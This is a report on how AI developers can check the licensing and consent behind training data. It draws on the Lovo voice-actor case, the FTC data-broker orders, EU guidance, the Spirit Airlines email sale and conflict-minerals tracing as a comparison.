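A developer could switch to a model whose publisher lists no training data, but that model would look cleaner only because there would be nothing to check. Jewitt and colleagues advise developers to treat missing disclosure as a risk in itself. Otherwise, developers would penalise the publishers who disclose the most.

If each of the 1,656 applications forms a chain with each of the 21 datasets, this model alone accounts for 34,776 chains, about 15% of the study's total. The 62.3% figure is a share of chains, so popular models count many times. It does not mean that 62.3% of datasets or applications have a problem.

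### What the chain studies leave out

Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so nobody can build a provenance chain for the rest. The team says it cannot tell which way this skews the results, because publishers who disclose their data may or may not be more careful about licences than others. The results also leave out companies' private models, which include most of those that the largest buyers of data produce. Formats for machine-readable provenance records exist, but nothing yet fills them in automatically.

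A changed label does not prove that anyone broke the law. The team compared labels, not full licence terms, and said in the February audit that they were not deciding whether a particular dataset's licence binds a particular model. If training is fair use, as Alsup held, a developer may not need the dataset's licence for that step. A court could also find that an application is not an adaptation of the data behind its model. Some of the 32,901 chains that lost a licence category may therefore be legal, even though the term "laundering" suggests wrongdoing. The measurements do show that a buyer cannot work out a dataset's terms from the label on a model or application built with it.

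### KL3M: checking the source instead of the label

A developer could ignore labels and start from sources whose legal status it can establish. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, did this for more than 132 million documents from 16 sources. They applied three tests in order:

1. Was the material free of copyright when it was created? US federal government documents and court opinions generally pass.
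2. If not, has it entered the public domain since? The project uses the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, for example, because newer ones are still in copyright.
3. If it is still in copyright, does the licence allow commercial use and adaptation, without share-alike terms, a ban on AI training or a demand for credit that a developer cannot meet?

They applied the tests to whole sources, then recorded each document's origin, its legal status and a code computed from its contents, so that anyone can check a single file or detect a change to it. Buyers of ordinary datasets are unlikely to get any of this.

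The third test excludes Wikipedia, whose licence requires credit and share-alike terms. When Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation what a developer would have to do to comply, it said that a general notice to customers would not be enough. Excluding Wikipedia is a significant loss because it was the most common named source in the 2023 audit, used in about 15% of the datasets.

The resulting dataset is large but narrow. By the project's estimate, it contains about 1.35 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and 72% of them come from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Much of the rest consists of patents, court records and official publications. There is some variety, such as a document on cooking poultry safely, but hardly any modern fiction or everyday conversation. Bommarito and colleagues suggest adding selected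 licensed material, but the developer would then have to rely on vendors' promises again.

Using even these sources requires some legal judgement. Most of the collection is securities filings, which companies write, so including them depends on the third test and on the view that disclosure law and the filing system's terms give the public enough rights. About 5% comes from RECAP, an archive of federal court documents. The project counts these as free to use partly because the non-profit that runs the archive has dedicated them to the public domain. But private lawyers write many court filings, and the non-profit can give up only its own rights. Bommarito and colleagues also describe the UK's Open Government Licence as restricting computational analysis, yet include UK legislation under it.

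These weaknesses are much smaller than those of Books3, and a sceptical buyer can find them because the project states a legal basis for every source. However, the tests cover only copyright and contract, not whether the litigants and witnesses named in the court records would agree to this use of their information.

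## Voice recordings and app data: when consent does not cover AI training

A voice recording could pass KL3M's copyright tests even if the speaker had not agreed to its use in AI training. Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, say they had agreed to a different use when they sold recordings to Lovo, a company that offers AI voice-overs by subscription. Lovo paid the agreed price, but the parties dispute which uses the actors had agreed to.

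### Lehrman v. Lovo

Lovo found both actors on the freelance marketplace Fiverr and approached them under usernames that did not mention the company. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg", whom the actors identify as Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, asked Sage for recordings. When she asked what they were for, he said they were test scripts for radio advertisements that "will only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort". Lovo paid her $400. In May 2020 another user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, offered Lehrman work for "research purposes". Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for any other project, then delivered the recordings for $1,200.

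In 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling voice clones, software that reads any text aloud in a particular person's voice, of Lehrman as "Kyle Snow" and of Sage as "Sally Coleman". The actors also allege that Lovo used Lehrman's recordings to train its general speech generator, Genny, and that the company played Sage's real voice next to the clone in a pitch to investors.

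Most of this is the actors' account. Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, presumed it true because Lovo had asked the judge to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence. But Lovo acknowledged in a 2023 reply to the actors' lawyers that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, though it called the use "fully permissioned".

Lovo's claim to permission relied on Fiverr's terms of service. One paragraph gives the buyer all intellectual property rights in delivered work. The next gives buyers of voice-overs only "basic rights", which exclude commercials unless the buyer pays extra, which Lovo had not done. Oetken found it plausible that the narrower paragraph prevails and that the private messages narrowed the permission further. Anyone buying recordings second-hand could miss these limits. A developer who asked Lovo for its contract with the actors might have received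 the terms of service, stopped reading at the paragraph that grants all rights, and never seen the most important promises, which were in the private messages.

Oetken ruled on the main claims as follows.

| Claim | Ruling, July 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The messages plausibly limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law, which requires written consent to use a living person's voice in advertising or trade | Continues | "Voice" includes a recognisable clone, even under an invented name |
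| New York consumer protection law | Continues | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it plausibly lacked |
| Copyright: playing Sage's recording to investors | Continues | Lovo used the recording itself, to promote its product |
| Copyright: training Genny | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of its sound |
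| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The voices did not function as trademarks, and false claims about licences fall outside this law |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The actors alleged a broken promise, which is a matter for contract law, and no loss that fraud law compensates |

The claim is proceeding but has not been proven. Oetken wrote in the ruling, however, that Lovo's customers could also be liable under the Civil Rights Law, because it applies to anyone who uses a person's voice in trade without written consent. Lovo's assurance that they had full commercial rights would not change that. The risk is clearest for a company that publishes speech in a recognisable voice. A developer whose model was trained on thousands of voices and reproduces none of them has a better argument that it has not used anyone's voice in this sense.

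The copyright claim about training could have helped settle that developer's position. The actors pleaded it again, and Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) asked Oetken to reject it. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which normally closes a company, and Oetken paused the case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The hearing scheduled for June did not take place. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, so an indemnity from it would be worth little to a customer.

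### Suits over public recordings

In May 2026, a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued nine companies. The plaintiffs say that these companies, unlike Lovo with its actors, never asked them anything. Loevy & Loevy's *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits*, the announcement by the plaintiffs' law firm, names Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the defendants. The others are Adobe, Samsung and ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software.

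The suits rely mainly on Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires a company to notify people and get their written release before collecting a voiceprint, a set of voice measurements that can identify the speaker. The company must also publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026).

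Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) accuses ElevenLabs of training its cloning products on publicly available professional recordings. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) makes a similar accusation about Meta's voice products, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports the same theory in the suit against Nvidia. Yelovets stresses in *When a voice becomes data* (October 2026) that none of this is proven. Meta calls the claim against it incorrect. In late July, Meta and Google asked judges to dismiss their cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

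Apple's lawyers object that the plaintiffs have shown only that their recordings are on the internet, not that Apple trained on them. That may be a good legal argument, but Apple is the party that knows what it trained on, and even the public summaries that some laws require of developers need not list individual recordings. It is hard for a narrator to tell by listening to a synthetic voice whether their recordings were used to train it, much as it is hard for a buyer to tell by listening to a vendor's files whether they were lawfully obtained.

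Users' agreement to a platform's general terms may cover the platform's own use of their data. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a Facebook user's suit because the user had agreed to let Meta use his personal data when he opened his account. Another California judge let an Illinois woman's case proceed, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, because it was still in dispute whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. Neither ruling would help an outside buyer much, because someone who lets Meta use their data has not obviously agreed to let Meta sell it.

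### Google's face scans

In 2019 Google needed scans of many different faces to train the face unlock feature of its upcoming Pixel 4 phone. The staffing company Randstad supplied temporary workers to collect them. Google confirmed that it was offering volunteers $5 gift cards for scans and said it wanted the feature to work for people of all skin tones.

That October, several of the workers told the New York *Daily News* that they had also been instructed to mislead people. They said they were sent to find people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and rushed them through the consent screen. Some said they were told to present the scan as a game. Google suspended the project and said the conduct described would break its rules for research with volunteers. The workers' accounts are still allegations.

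If the allegations are true, Google's consent log would still have shown a correctly worded, dated agreement for each scan, from a real person who had tapped the button. An auditor comparing the scans with the log would have found nothing wrong. To discover the problem, the auditor would have had to interview the temporary workers, watch them at work or ask some of the volunteers what they thought they had agreed to. Volunteers with no fixed address would have been hard to find for questioning.

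### Purpose, resale and withdrawal

In both cases the recruiter allegedly misstated the purpose, so a buyer should ask for more than the final form. It should also get the advertisement, the recruiter's script and any messages in which people asked how their recordings would be used. Lehrman and Sage both asked this before delivering anything, and a buyer who read the answers would have seen that neither had agreed to a commercial voice clone.

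Consent wording would be most useful if it named AI training, specified whether the company may build a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice, and allowed the company to transfer the recording to other companies, since resale needs its own permission. If the wording covers only "research", the buyer has to argue about whether a commercial product counts. The actors in the Lovo case say that academic voice research is a defined field that excludes commercial products.

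Withdrawal is harder because training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and does not store each recording where someone can remove it. Deleting a file from the training dataset does not change those numbers. The developer can retrain the model without the file, which is expensive, or try techniques for removing the file's influence from the existing model, which do not reliably remove all of it. A voice clone is easier to withdraw because it is a separate item in a catalogue. Lovo says it removed the clones Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman after the actors complained, though the actors say the voices remained available. Removing them would not have undone whatever Lehrman's recordings contributed to Genny.

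A workable agreement would let people withdraw freely until training starts, and would keep the recordings of anyone who withdraws after that out of later models. The developer could honour this only if someone had kept a record of which files belong to whom. A vendor that removes every identifier, as sellers of de-identified workplace records do, may make withdrawal impossible. The contractor could solve this by labelling each person's files with a code and keeping the list that matches codes to names, though this would work only while the contractor stays in business.

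### The FTC's supplier assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered some data brokers to check whether the people whose data they buy gave consent. X-Mode Social, now called Outlogic, sold mobile phone location data that it collected through its own apps and through code that other companies put in theirs, or bought from other brokers.

In January 2024 the FTC accused X-Mode of selling data that could reveal visits to medical clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters. It also alleged that X-Mode had not told people that its customers included government contractors working on national security, and had given app makers a sample privacy notice that left this out. X-Mode settled, so no court decided whether the accusations were true. The settlement order requires it to run a supplier assessment programme with these steps:

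1. Assess each supplier within 30 days of making a data-sharing agreement with it, or within 30 days of the order for existing suppliers, to confirm that people consented to the collection, use and sale of their location data.
2. Repeat the assessment every year.
3. Keep records of the suppliers' responses.
4. Stop using and selling any location data for which people have not consented.

The FTC imposed a similar programme on another location-data company, InMarket, in the same year.

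The fourth step is the most valuable because it ensures that a failed check has consequences for the buyer. The first is weaker than it looks because X-Mode could carry it out by sending suppliers a questionnaire. The order requires X-Mode to keep their answers, but it does not have to ask any phone users. An app maker that had copied X-Mode's sample notice could truthfully have answered that it showed users a privacy notice and got their agreement, even though, if the FTC is right about the notice, those users did not know who would get their data.

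Developers can check consent for app data more thoroughly with little effort, by having someone install the app, go through the consent screens and take screenshots. These show only what new users see today, so for data collected in the past the developer would also need dated copies of earlier versions.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC's order against X-Mode also requires the company to delete its old location data, and any model or other product built from it, unless it obtains people's consent or makes the data anonymous or no longer sensitive. The order covers data X-Mode bought as well as data it collected, so it is more relevant to AI developers than most of the FTC's other deletion orders.

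The FTC had used this remedy against Everalbum, which ran Ever, an app people used to store and organise their photos. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum took millions of face images from users' photos, combined them with public datasets, and used the combined data to develop face-recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the face data it had derived without proper consent and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

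In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its in-store face-recognition system and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. A developer could therefore be asked to delete data years after buying it if the seller comes under such an order. In another 2023 settlement, Amazon paid $25 million over accusations that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings too long and had not fully honoured parents' deletion requests. Once people have asked Amazon to delete recordings, it may no longer use them to create or improve its products, which is similar to the cut-off suggested above.

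Having to delete a model is a far greater threat to a developer than a fine of a few million dollars. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion over pirated books but kept its models. However, the FTC's deletion orders bind only the companies they name, and each followed an investigation, so they do not create a general duty to assess suppliers.

### What European regulators ask of a buyer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal basis for it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. A company that obtains data indirectly must also normally tell those people that it has their data and where it came from, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A developer that has speaker codes but no names will probably rely on that exception.

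The CNIL, the French regulator, asks developers who reuse someone else's dataset to make sure that it is not manifestly unlawful. They should check that:

- the dataset's description says where the data came from;
- the dataset does not obviously result from a crime, and no court or regulator has banned its use or ordered its deletion;
- there are no glaring doubts about its lawfulness, which means in particular that the conditions of collection are well enough documented;
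- it contains no sensitive data, such as health information, or criminal records, or else the developer has made further checks on these.

When a developer gets the data from a seller, the CNIL also recommends a contract that records the source, the context of collection, the legal basis and what people were told. The seller must separately establish that it may share the data for this purpose. A developer who made these checks would have rejected Books3, but would have been less likely to catch Lovo's recordings. Paying a voice actor to read a script is not manifestly unlawful, and the seller could have supplied a source, a context and a contract.

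In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 in response to questions from the Irish regulator. The opinion covers what happens after a company has developed a model with unlawfully processed personal data. The consequences depend largely on whether the model still contains personal data. The board treats a model as anonymous only if anyone using the means reasonably likely to be used would be very unlikely to extract personal data about the people in the training data, either directly or by asking the model questions.

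If the model is not anonymous and another company deploys it, that company should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law. The board mentions checking the source of the data and whether a court or regulator has found a violation, and it expects a more detailed assessment when the risks to people are greater. If the company that trained the model also deploys it, regulators decide case by case how far the original violation makes the later use unlawful. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the violation should not affect its later operation, although the regulator can still punish the developer for the training. The board says regulators may fine a developer, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part or all of a dataset or, where proportionate, the model.

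The exception for anonymous models gives developers a good reason to prevent models from memorising their training data, but does little for the people whose data was used. It would not help a company like Lovo, because the board cites a model tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice as an example of one that cannot be anonymous. For other models, the buyer has to decide what an "appropriate" assessment is, and the board does not say how many records to inspect or how far back along the chain to check.

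Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, but this does not make earlier use of their data unlawful. They can usually ask the developer to erase their data from its files. They may also be able to make the developer change a finished model, but that depends largely on whether the model contains their data, which they can rarely show.

### California's broker register

California requires data brokers to register with the state every year, and since 2026 they have had to state whether they sell or share personal data with developers of generative AI. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) mentions this rule alongside similar ones for sales to foreign actors, governments and law enforcement. The rule gives the public its first list of brokers that admit to supplying the AI industry, but it does not require brokers to show that people agreed to those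 sales.

The rule also misses part of the trade, because California defines a broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the data of people with whom it has no direct relationship. A contractor that pays people to record conversations through its own app has a direct relationship with them, so it may not count as a broker, though a vendor that buys and resells the recordings could.

Three studies suggest that registered brokers often ignore their existing duties. The first, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), investigated all 543 brokers on the 2024 register. One of the researchers, a California resident, used the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) to request their own data from the brokers. Excluding duplicate entries and brokers the team could not contact, this came to 454 requests over about seven months.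 About 43% of the brokers never answered. Most of those that did had no data on the researcher, who still had to send them personal details to prove their identity.

The second study tested requests to delete data and to stop its sale, which people make far more often. In late 2025, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026), in *Let My Data Go*, created two fictitious Californians with email addresses and dates of birth, and sent 322 deletion requests for one and 358 opt-out requests for the other. Only 97 brokers reported the result of the deletion request; the other 70% did not. When handling opt-out requests, 22% of brokers tried to verify the person's identity, which California forbids for these requests.

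Because the people were fictional, the team could not tell whether a broker would have deleted real data, and some brokers may have ignored the requests as fraudulent. Others may have treated the confirmation page on their website as their answer. But about 2.5% of the brokers contacted for deletion replied that they had deleted the data of a person who did not exist, which requests for real people could not have revealed. A developer therefore has reason to doubt a broker's written confirmation that it has removed everyone who withdrew consent. One broker also attached a sample of its records, which contained information about real people.

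Gueorguieva and colleagues visited the websites of all 522 registered brokers before and after a reporting deadline in July 2025, and found that only 9% met every requirement to report the requests they had received. They then tried the request process at 250 randomly chosen brokers. At 43%, people could not exercise all of their rights because of problems such as a broken link or a missing form, and 64% had at least one feature that made requests substantially harder.

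None of the studies tested whether brokers had obtained their data lawfully. A broker can leave requests unanswered and still have good consent records, and some failures were probably due to bad web design. Still, a broker that cannot find one person's data on request would have trouble telling a developer what that person had agreed to. The developer can run the same test before buying by asking volunteers whose data the broker holds to request access, then checking the replies.

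The official register is not a reliable substitute for such a test. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the state had replaced missing figures with zeros, so a broker that had received no requests looked the same as one that had not filled in the form. Brokers also supply the new statements about AI sales themselves.

To make deletion easier, California lets residents send a single request to every registered broker through a state website. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026, but they have up to 45 days to collect them and another 45 to act. In mid-November, van Kempen and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how well the system worked. From 2028, brokers must also hire outside auditors every three years to check their compliance with the deletion law. They must give the results to the state agency if it asks, and a developer placing a large order could insist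 on seeing them too.

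## Spirit Airlines: selling a bankrupt company's emails to train AI

Spirit Airlines, a US budget carrier, arranged to sell its employees' emails, chats and personnel files to an AI developer without asking the employees. Spirit filed for bankruptcy in August 2025, and about 17,000 people lost their jobs when it stopped flying in May 2026. In August 2026 it auctioned its internal records to raise money for its creditors. Google won with a bid of $10 million and plans to train AI models on the records.

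### The auction and the objections

Google bid against Mercor, which connects AI labs with experts. According to The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*, Google opened at $5 million and Mercor countered with $5.2 million. Mercor then offered $7 million if it could take the raw files and de-identify them itself, meaning remove or alter the details that connect a record to a person. Raw files are evidently worth more to a buyer, though it is hard to tell how much more, because Mercor eventually bid $7.5 million for the de-identified version.

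According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the data schedule attached to the August sale agreement listed 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million messages from the chat program Microsoft Teams, and about 30 million lines of source code. It also listed personnel records for 175,658 people, going back to 1986, with 3.4 million payroll records and 148,018 tax forms. The email count may be far too low, since a November court filing put the archive at about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026).

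Spirit left its 97.5 million customer profiles out of the sale. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the union for its cabin crew, objected to the deal, arguing that employees' data was more confidential than customers' data but had much less protection. AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google* quotes the union's filing. The union asked the court to exclude all flight attendant data.

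In October, 121 members of Congress wrote to the heads of Google and Spirit in support of the employees, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Hoyle (2026). They argued that removing names does not make a dataset anonymous, because AI systems can combine scattered details to identify people. They wanted the companies to exclude as much employee information as possible, agree on a de-identification method with the workers, and ban any use of the data to profile groups of staff.

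Google accepted new terms in November, and the union withdrew its objection on the 9th. The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA called the result "an historic win" in *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026). Judge Sean Lane approved the sale at a hearing on 17 November. According to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026), the union's withdrawal takes effect only when the court enters a written order that materially matches the one the union filed.

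### The safeguards

Google agreed not to take employees' health and medical data, alcohol and drug test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identification documents (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). The revised terms also exclude material that the union's collective agreement treats as confidential. Exclusion is the surest safeguard, because nobody can re-identify a record that Google never receives, but it works best for records that Spirit kept in a separate system. A table of drug test results is easy to leave out, but finding an email in which someone tells a manager about failing a test means searching at least 100 million emails. The reported exclusions do not include payroll records or time cards, which the lawmakers had specifically wanted left out.

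Under the August agreement, Spirit must have the rest de-identified before Google receives it. Spirit sends the files to a de-identification agent, a company that removes or transforms identifying details. The agent then certifies that the result meets California's privacy standard, which requires that nobody could reasonably link the data to a particular person. Health data must meet the federal standard for medical records. Google can comment on the process and must be satisfied with the certification.

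The agent must also preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person stay connected. Suppose the agent replaces a flight attendant's name with "Person 48213" everywhere. Google could then follow Person 48213 from a complaint about a supervisor to a crew schedule and a payslip. These connections make the archive valuable for training AI agents, because they link a request to what people did about it. But a former colleague who remembers which flights the attendant worked one week could find the matching schedule and, through it, the complaint and the payslip.

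Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that Google itself has resisted giving search data to rivals in competition cases by arguing that the data is almost impossible to truly anonymise. Google has a commercial motive to argue this, and search queries differ from office emails. But office emails are full of free text, which is probably the hardest kind of data to de-identify.

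The November terms add an independent assessor to review the de-identified data for the risk that someone could still identify people in it. The unions help choose the assessor, which is an improvement on the August terms, when only the buyer that had hired the agent checked the agent's work. How useful the review is depends on whether the assessor can stop a transfer or only comment on it.

Finally, Google promised not to knowingly try to identify people or profile employees. *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Google must also process the data in a secure environment and treat it as confidential. These terms restrain Google's staff, but a model could still repeat something it had memorised about a person without anyone intending it to. The August agreement also let Google pass the data to other companies if they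 accepted the same restriction, with no limit on how many times it could be passed on. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy startup Cloaked, told Smalley that each copy, licence or breach gives someone another chance to connect the details.

The court had one more adviser, a consumer privacy ombudsman. US bankruptcy law requires this neutral expert in some sales of customer information. The people checking the sale were therefore chosen and paid in quite different ways.

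| Checker | Who chooses | Who pays | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identification agent | Google, by naming one or accepting Spirit's choice | Google, on top of the $10 million | Its own work, against the legal standards |
| Independent assessor | The parties, in consultation with the unions | Not stated in the reported terms | Whether people are still identifiable |
| Consumer privacy ombudsman | The US Trustee, a Justice Department official | Normally the bankrupt company | Risks to customers |

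The Next Web calls Google's control over the agent, the company that cleans the data, standard commercial drafting. That is fair, since somebody has to hire the company, but it is misleading to describe the company's certificate as an independent check. Forest certifiers have a similar conflict of interest because their clients choose and pay them.

### Who owned the records and who agreed to the sale

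Spirit had a strong claim to the copyright in most of the archive, since US employers normally own the copyright in their staff's work. But the archive also contains documents other people wrote, such as suppliers' quotes and job applications. Someone who sends an email generally keeps the copyright in it, and the recipient owns only a copy. A bankruptcy court can clear other people's claims from property that a company sells, but the company generally cannot sell a copyright it never owned.

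Google accepted much of this risk. Spirit warranted only that it owned the assets and had authority to sell them, and that warranty expires when the sale closes. Google also waived any claim that the records infringe someone's rights, though it can still sue for fraud. Its better protection is probably that the owner of a US work must register the copyright before suing, and hardly anyone does that for an email. Google could also argue that training on the emails is fair use.

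Spirit's employees had not agreed to the sale of their emails, regardless of who owned them. "We did not and do not consent," the union's president, Sara Nelson, said in a statement published by its parent union, the CWA. Employers commonly tell staff that work accounts belong to the company and that managers may read them. An employee who accepts this has agreed to supervision, but not obviously to having those emails sold to Google for AI training.

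The settlement with the flight attendants' union comes closest to consent, because representatives of some of the people affected read the terms and won changes. But the union bargained over protections after Spirit had chosen a buyer. It also could not represent the managers and office workers who probably wrote much of the email, or everyone who had left the company since 1986.

People outside the company had even less say. Congress created the ombudsman's role in 2005 after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to auction a customer database that it had promised never to share. The law protects details that people give when they obtain something for personal, family or household use (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining consumer privacy ombudsman*). That covers a passenger's home address, but not an employee's payslip or a parts supplier's email about an unpaid invoice. Spirit's ombudsman recommended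 approving the sale as far as customers were concerned, but did not assess the risks to employees or third parties.

An outsider could in theory have objected in court. Spirit filed notice of the auction result at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. the following Monday. The union's challenge delayed approval by three months, but a supplier who had once emailed Spirit about a late payment had no particular reason to follow the case.

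Customers have had more choice in some earlier bankruptcies. When the bookshop chain Borders sold its customer list to Barnes & Noble in 2011, customers got 15 days to opt out. The ombudsman in the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe recommended "separate and affirmative" consent. Spirit could have offered its former employees an opt-out, since it had payroll records for many of them. Fully honouring it would have been difficult, because colleagues quote each other's emails in replies, but Spirit could at least have removed the mailboxes of those who opted out.

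### Why de-identification does not supply consent

De-identification makes it less likely that Google, or someone who steals the archive, will learn about a particular person's pay or quarrels at work. But people may object for other reasons. A scheduler might not want her emails to help train software that does her job, or might want a share of the $10 million. Replacing her name with a number addresses neither objection, and makes it harder for her to withdraw later.

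De-identification often replaces consent because US privacy laws generally exempt data that meets their de-identification standards. Lane found that the "procedures for the deidentification, transformation and preparation of the data" comply with data protection law. This finding supports the legality of the process but does not show that the employees consented.

There is still a reasonable case for the sale. A bankrupt company is supposed to get as much as it can for its creditors, and deleting the archive would earn them nothing. Some of those creditors are former employees. In August the flight attendants' union said Spirit still owed its members accrued vacation and sick pay. The archive is also mostly about running an airline, and people who write work emails usually know their employer can read them. Google has said it does not want personal information, and it accepted stricter terms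 when the unions pushed for them.

These arguments are stronger for selling the maintenance logs and source code than for selling the emails and payroll records. The money is also modest for the number of people affected. If all of it went to the 17,000 people who lost their jobs, each would get less than $600.

### Private sales with no court or union

Spirit's employees could at least contest the terms of the sale, because a bankrupt company needs a judge's approval to sell its archive. Most companies that sell their archives do it by private contract. SimpleClosure, a service that winds up failed startups, began selling their data through its own platform in April 2026. SmarterArticles, drawing on reports in *Forbes* and *MIT Technology Review*, reports nearly 100 deals by April, typically for $10,000 to $100,000 each, and more than 150 by October. SimpleClosure expected to return over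 $10 million to startups by the end of the year, about what Google paid for Spirit's archive alone. One founder got roughly $25,000 for his crypto company's code and expected about $15,000 more for its files and messages on Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

Mercor buys privately too. It has been looking for closed or acquired startups that will sell their Slack messages, emails and recorded Zoom meetings, with offers of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026). Brokers also approach other companies, and pitches seen by WIRED offered one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Companies may settle for less than these offers.

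In a private sale, the founders can agree on terms with the buyer without a public filing or an ombudsman. Stenlund (2026) warns in *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl* that employees may never hear about it. De-identification also protects employees less in a small company. If only one of a startup's eight employees handled payroll, anyone who knew the company could identify that person, even under the label "Person 3".

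Lawmakers in Washington state have proposed a Worker Data Privacy Act that would ban employers from selling workplace records, even de-identified ones (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, says state law now lets employers treat staff messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". The bill would protect workers without a union, who are the majority.

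A buyer could do some of the missing checks itself by reading the startup's employment and contractor agreements to see who owns the code, looking for confidentiality clauses in the startup's customer contracts, and asking for proof that the staff agreed to the sale, or at least knew about it. It should do this before paying, because a startup that is closing down will soon no longer exist to honour a warranty.

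## Conflict minerals: company reports, smelter audits and mine tags

A developer that buys a failed startup's Slack messages can at least question the founder selling them, but a phone maker usually can't question the person who dug up its metal. The tantalum in a phone's capacitors starts as an ore called coltan and passes through traders, an exporter, a smelter and several component makers. Since 2010, governments and industry have tried to trace such metal with public reports by manufacturers, audits of smelters and numbered tags on bags of ore. The results have been poor, and most of the failures could happen with data too.

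### Armed groups and the mines of eastern Congo

About 120 armed groups were active in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2020, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Many of these groups profit from gold and from the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten, which the trade calls the 3T minerals. They charge diggers a daily fee to enter a mine and collect monthly payments from traders and pit managers. Smugglers then take the ore to Rwanda or slip it into the legal trade. The International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023. Armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 55% of the gold sites and 35% of the 3T sites.

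Minerals help pay for the fighting but are not its main cause, so the war would continue even if a manufacturer traced all its tantalum correctly. Land disputes, ethnic tension and interference by neighbouring countries also contribute, and the armed groups have other income. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, collected an average of $27,000 a month in 2022 from people carrying goods across one border post.

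### The OECD's five steps for minerals

The OECD wrote guidance for mineral buyers long before it wrote any for AI. The third edition, from 2016, has five steps:

1. Establish strong management systems in the company.
2. Identify and assess the risks in the supply chain.
3. Design and carry out a strategy for responding to them.
4. Have independent auditors examine the due diligence of smelters and refiners.
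5. Report every year on the company's due diligence.

Most of this resembles the OECD's AI guidance, but the minerals guidance is more specific about where to audit and when to stop buying. Under the minerals guidance, a buyer should leave a supplier if it sees a reasonable risk that the supplier is supporting an armed group, even indirectly. The AI guidance treats leaving a supplier as a last resort and does not single out a stage of the data trade for audits.

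### Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act

In July 2010, Congress put a reporting duty into Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, issued the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. The law does not forbid buying minerals that finance an armed group. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that finds it has bought such minerals faces no sanctions and only has to report it. Congress hoped that publicity would pressure buyers, and through them the armed groups.

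The rule applies to companies that file reports with the SEC, mainly those with publicly traded shares, if they make products that need one of the minerals or hire someone else to make them. A headphone company would go through it as follows:

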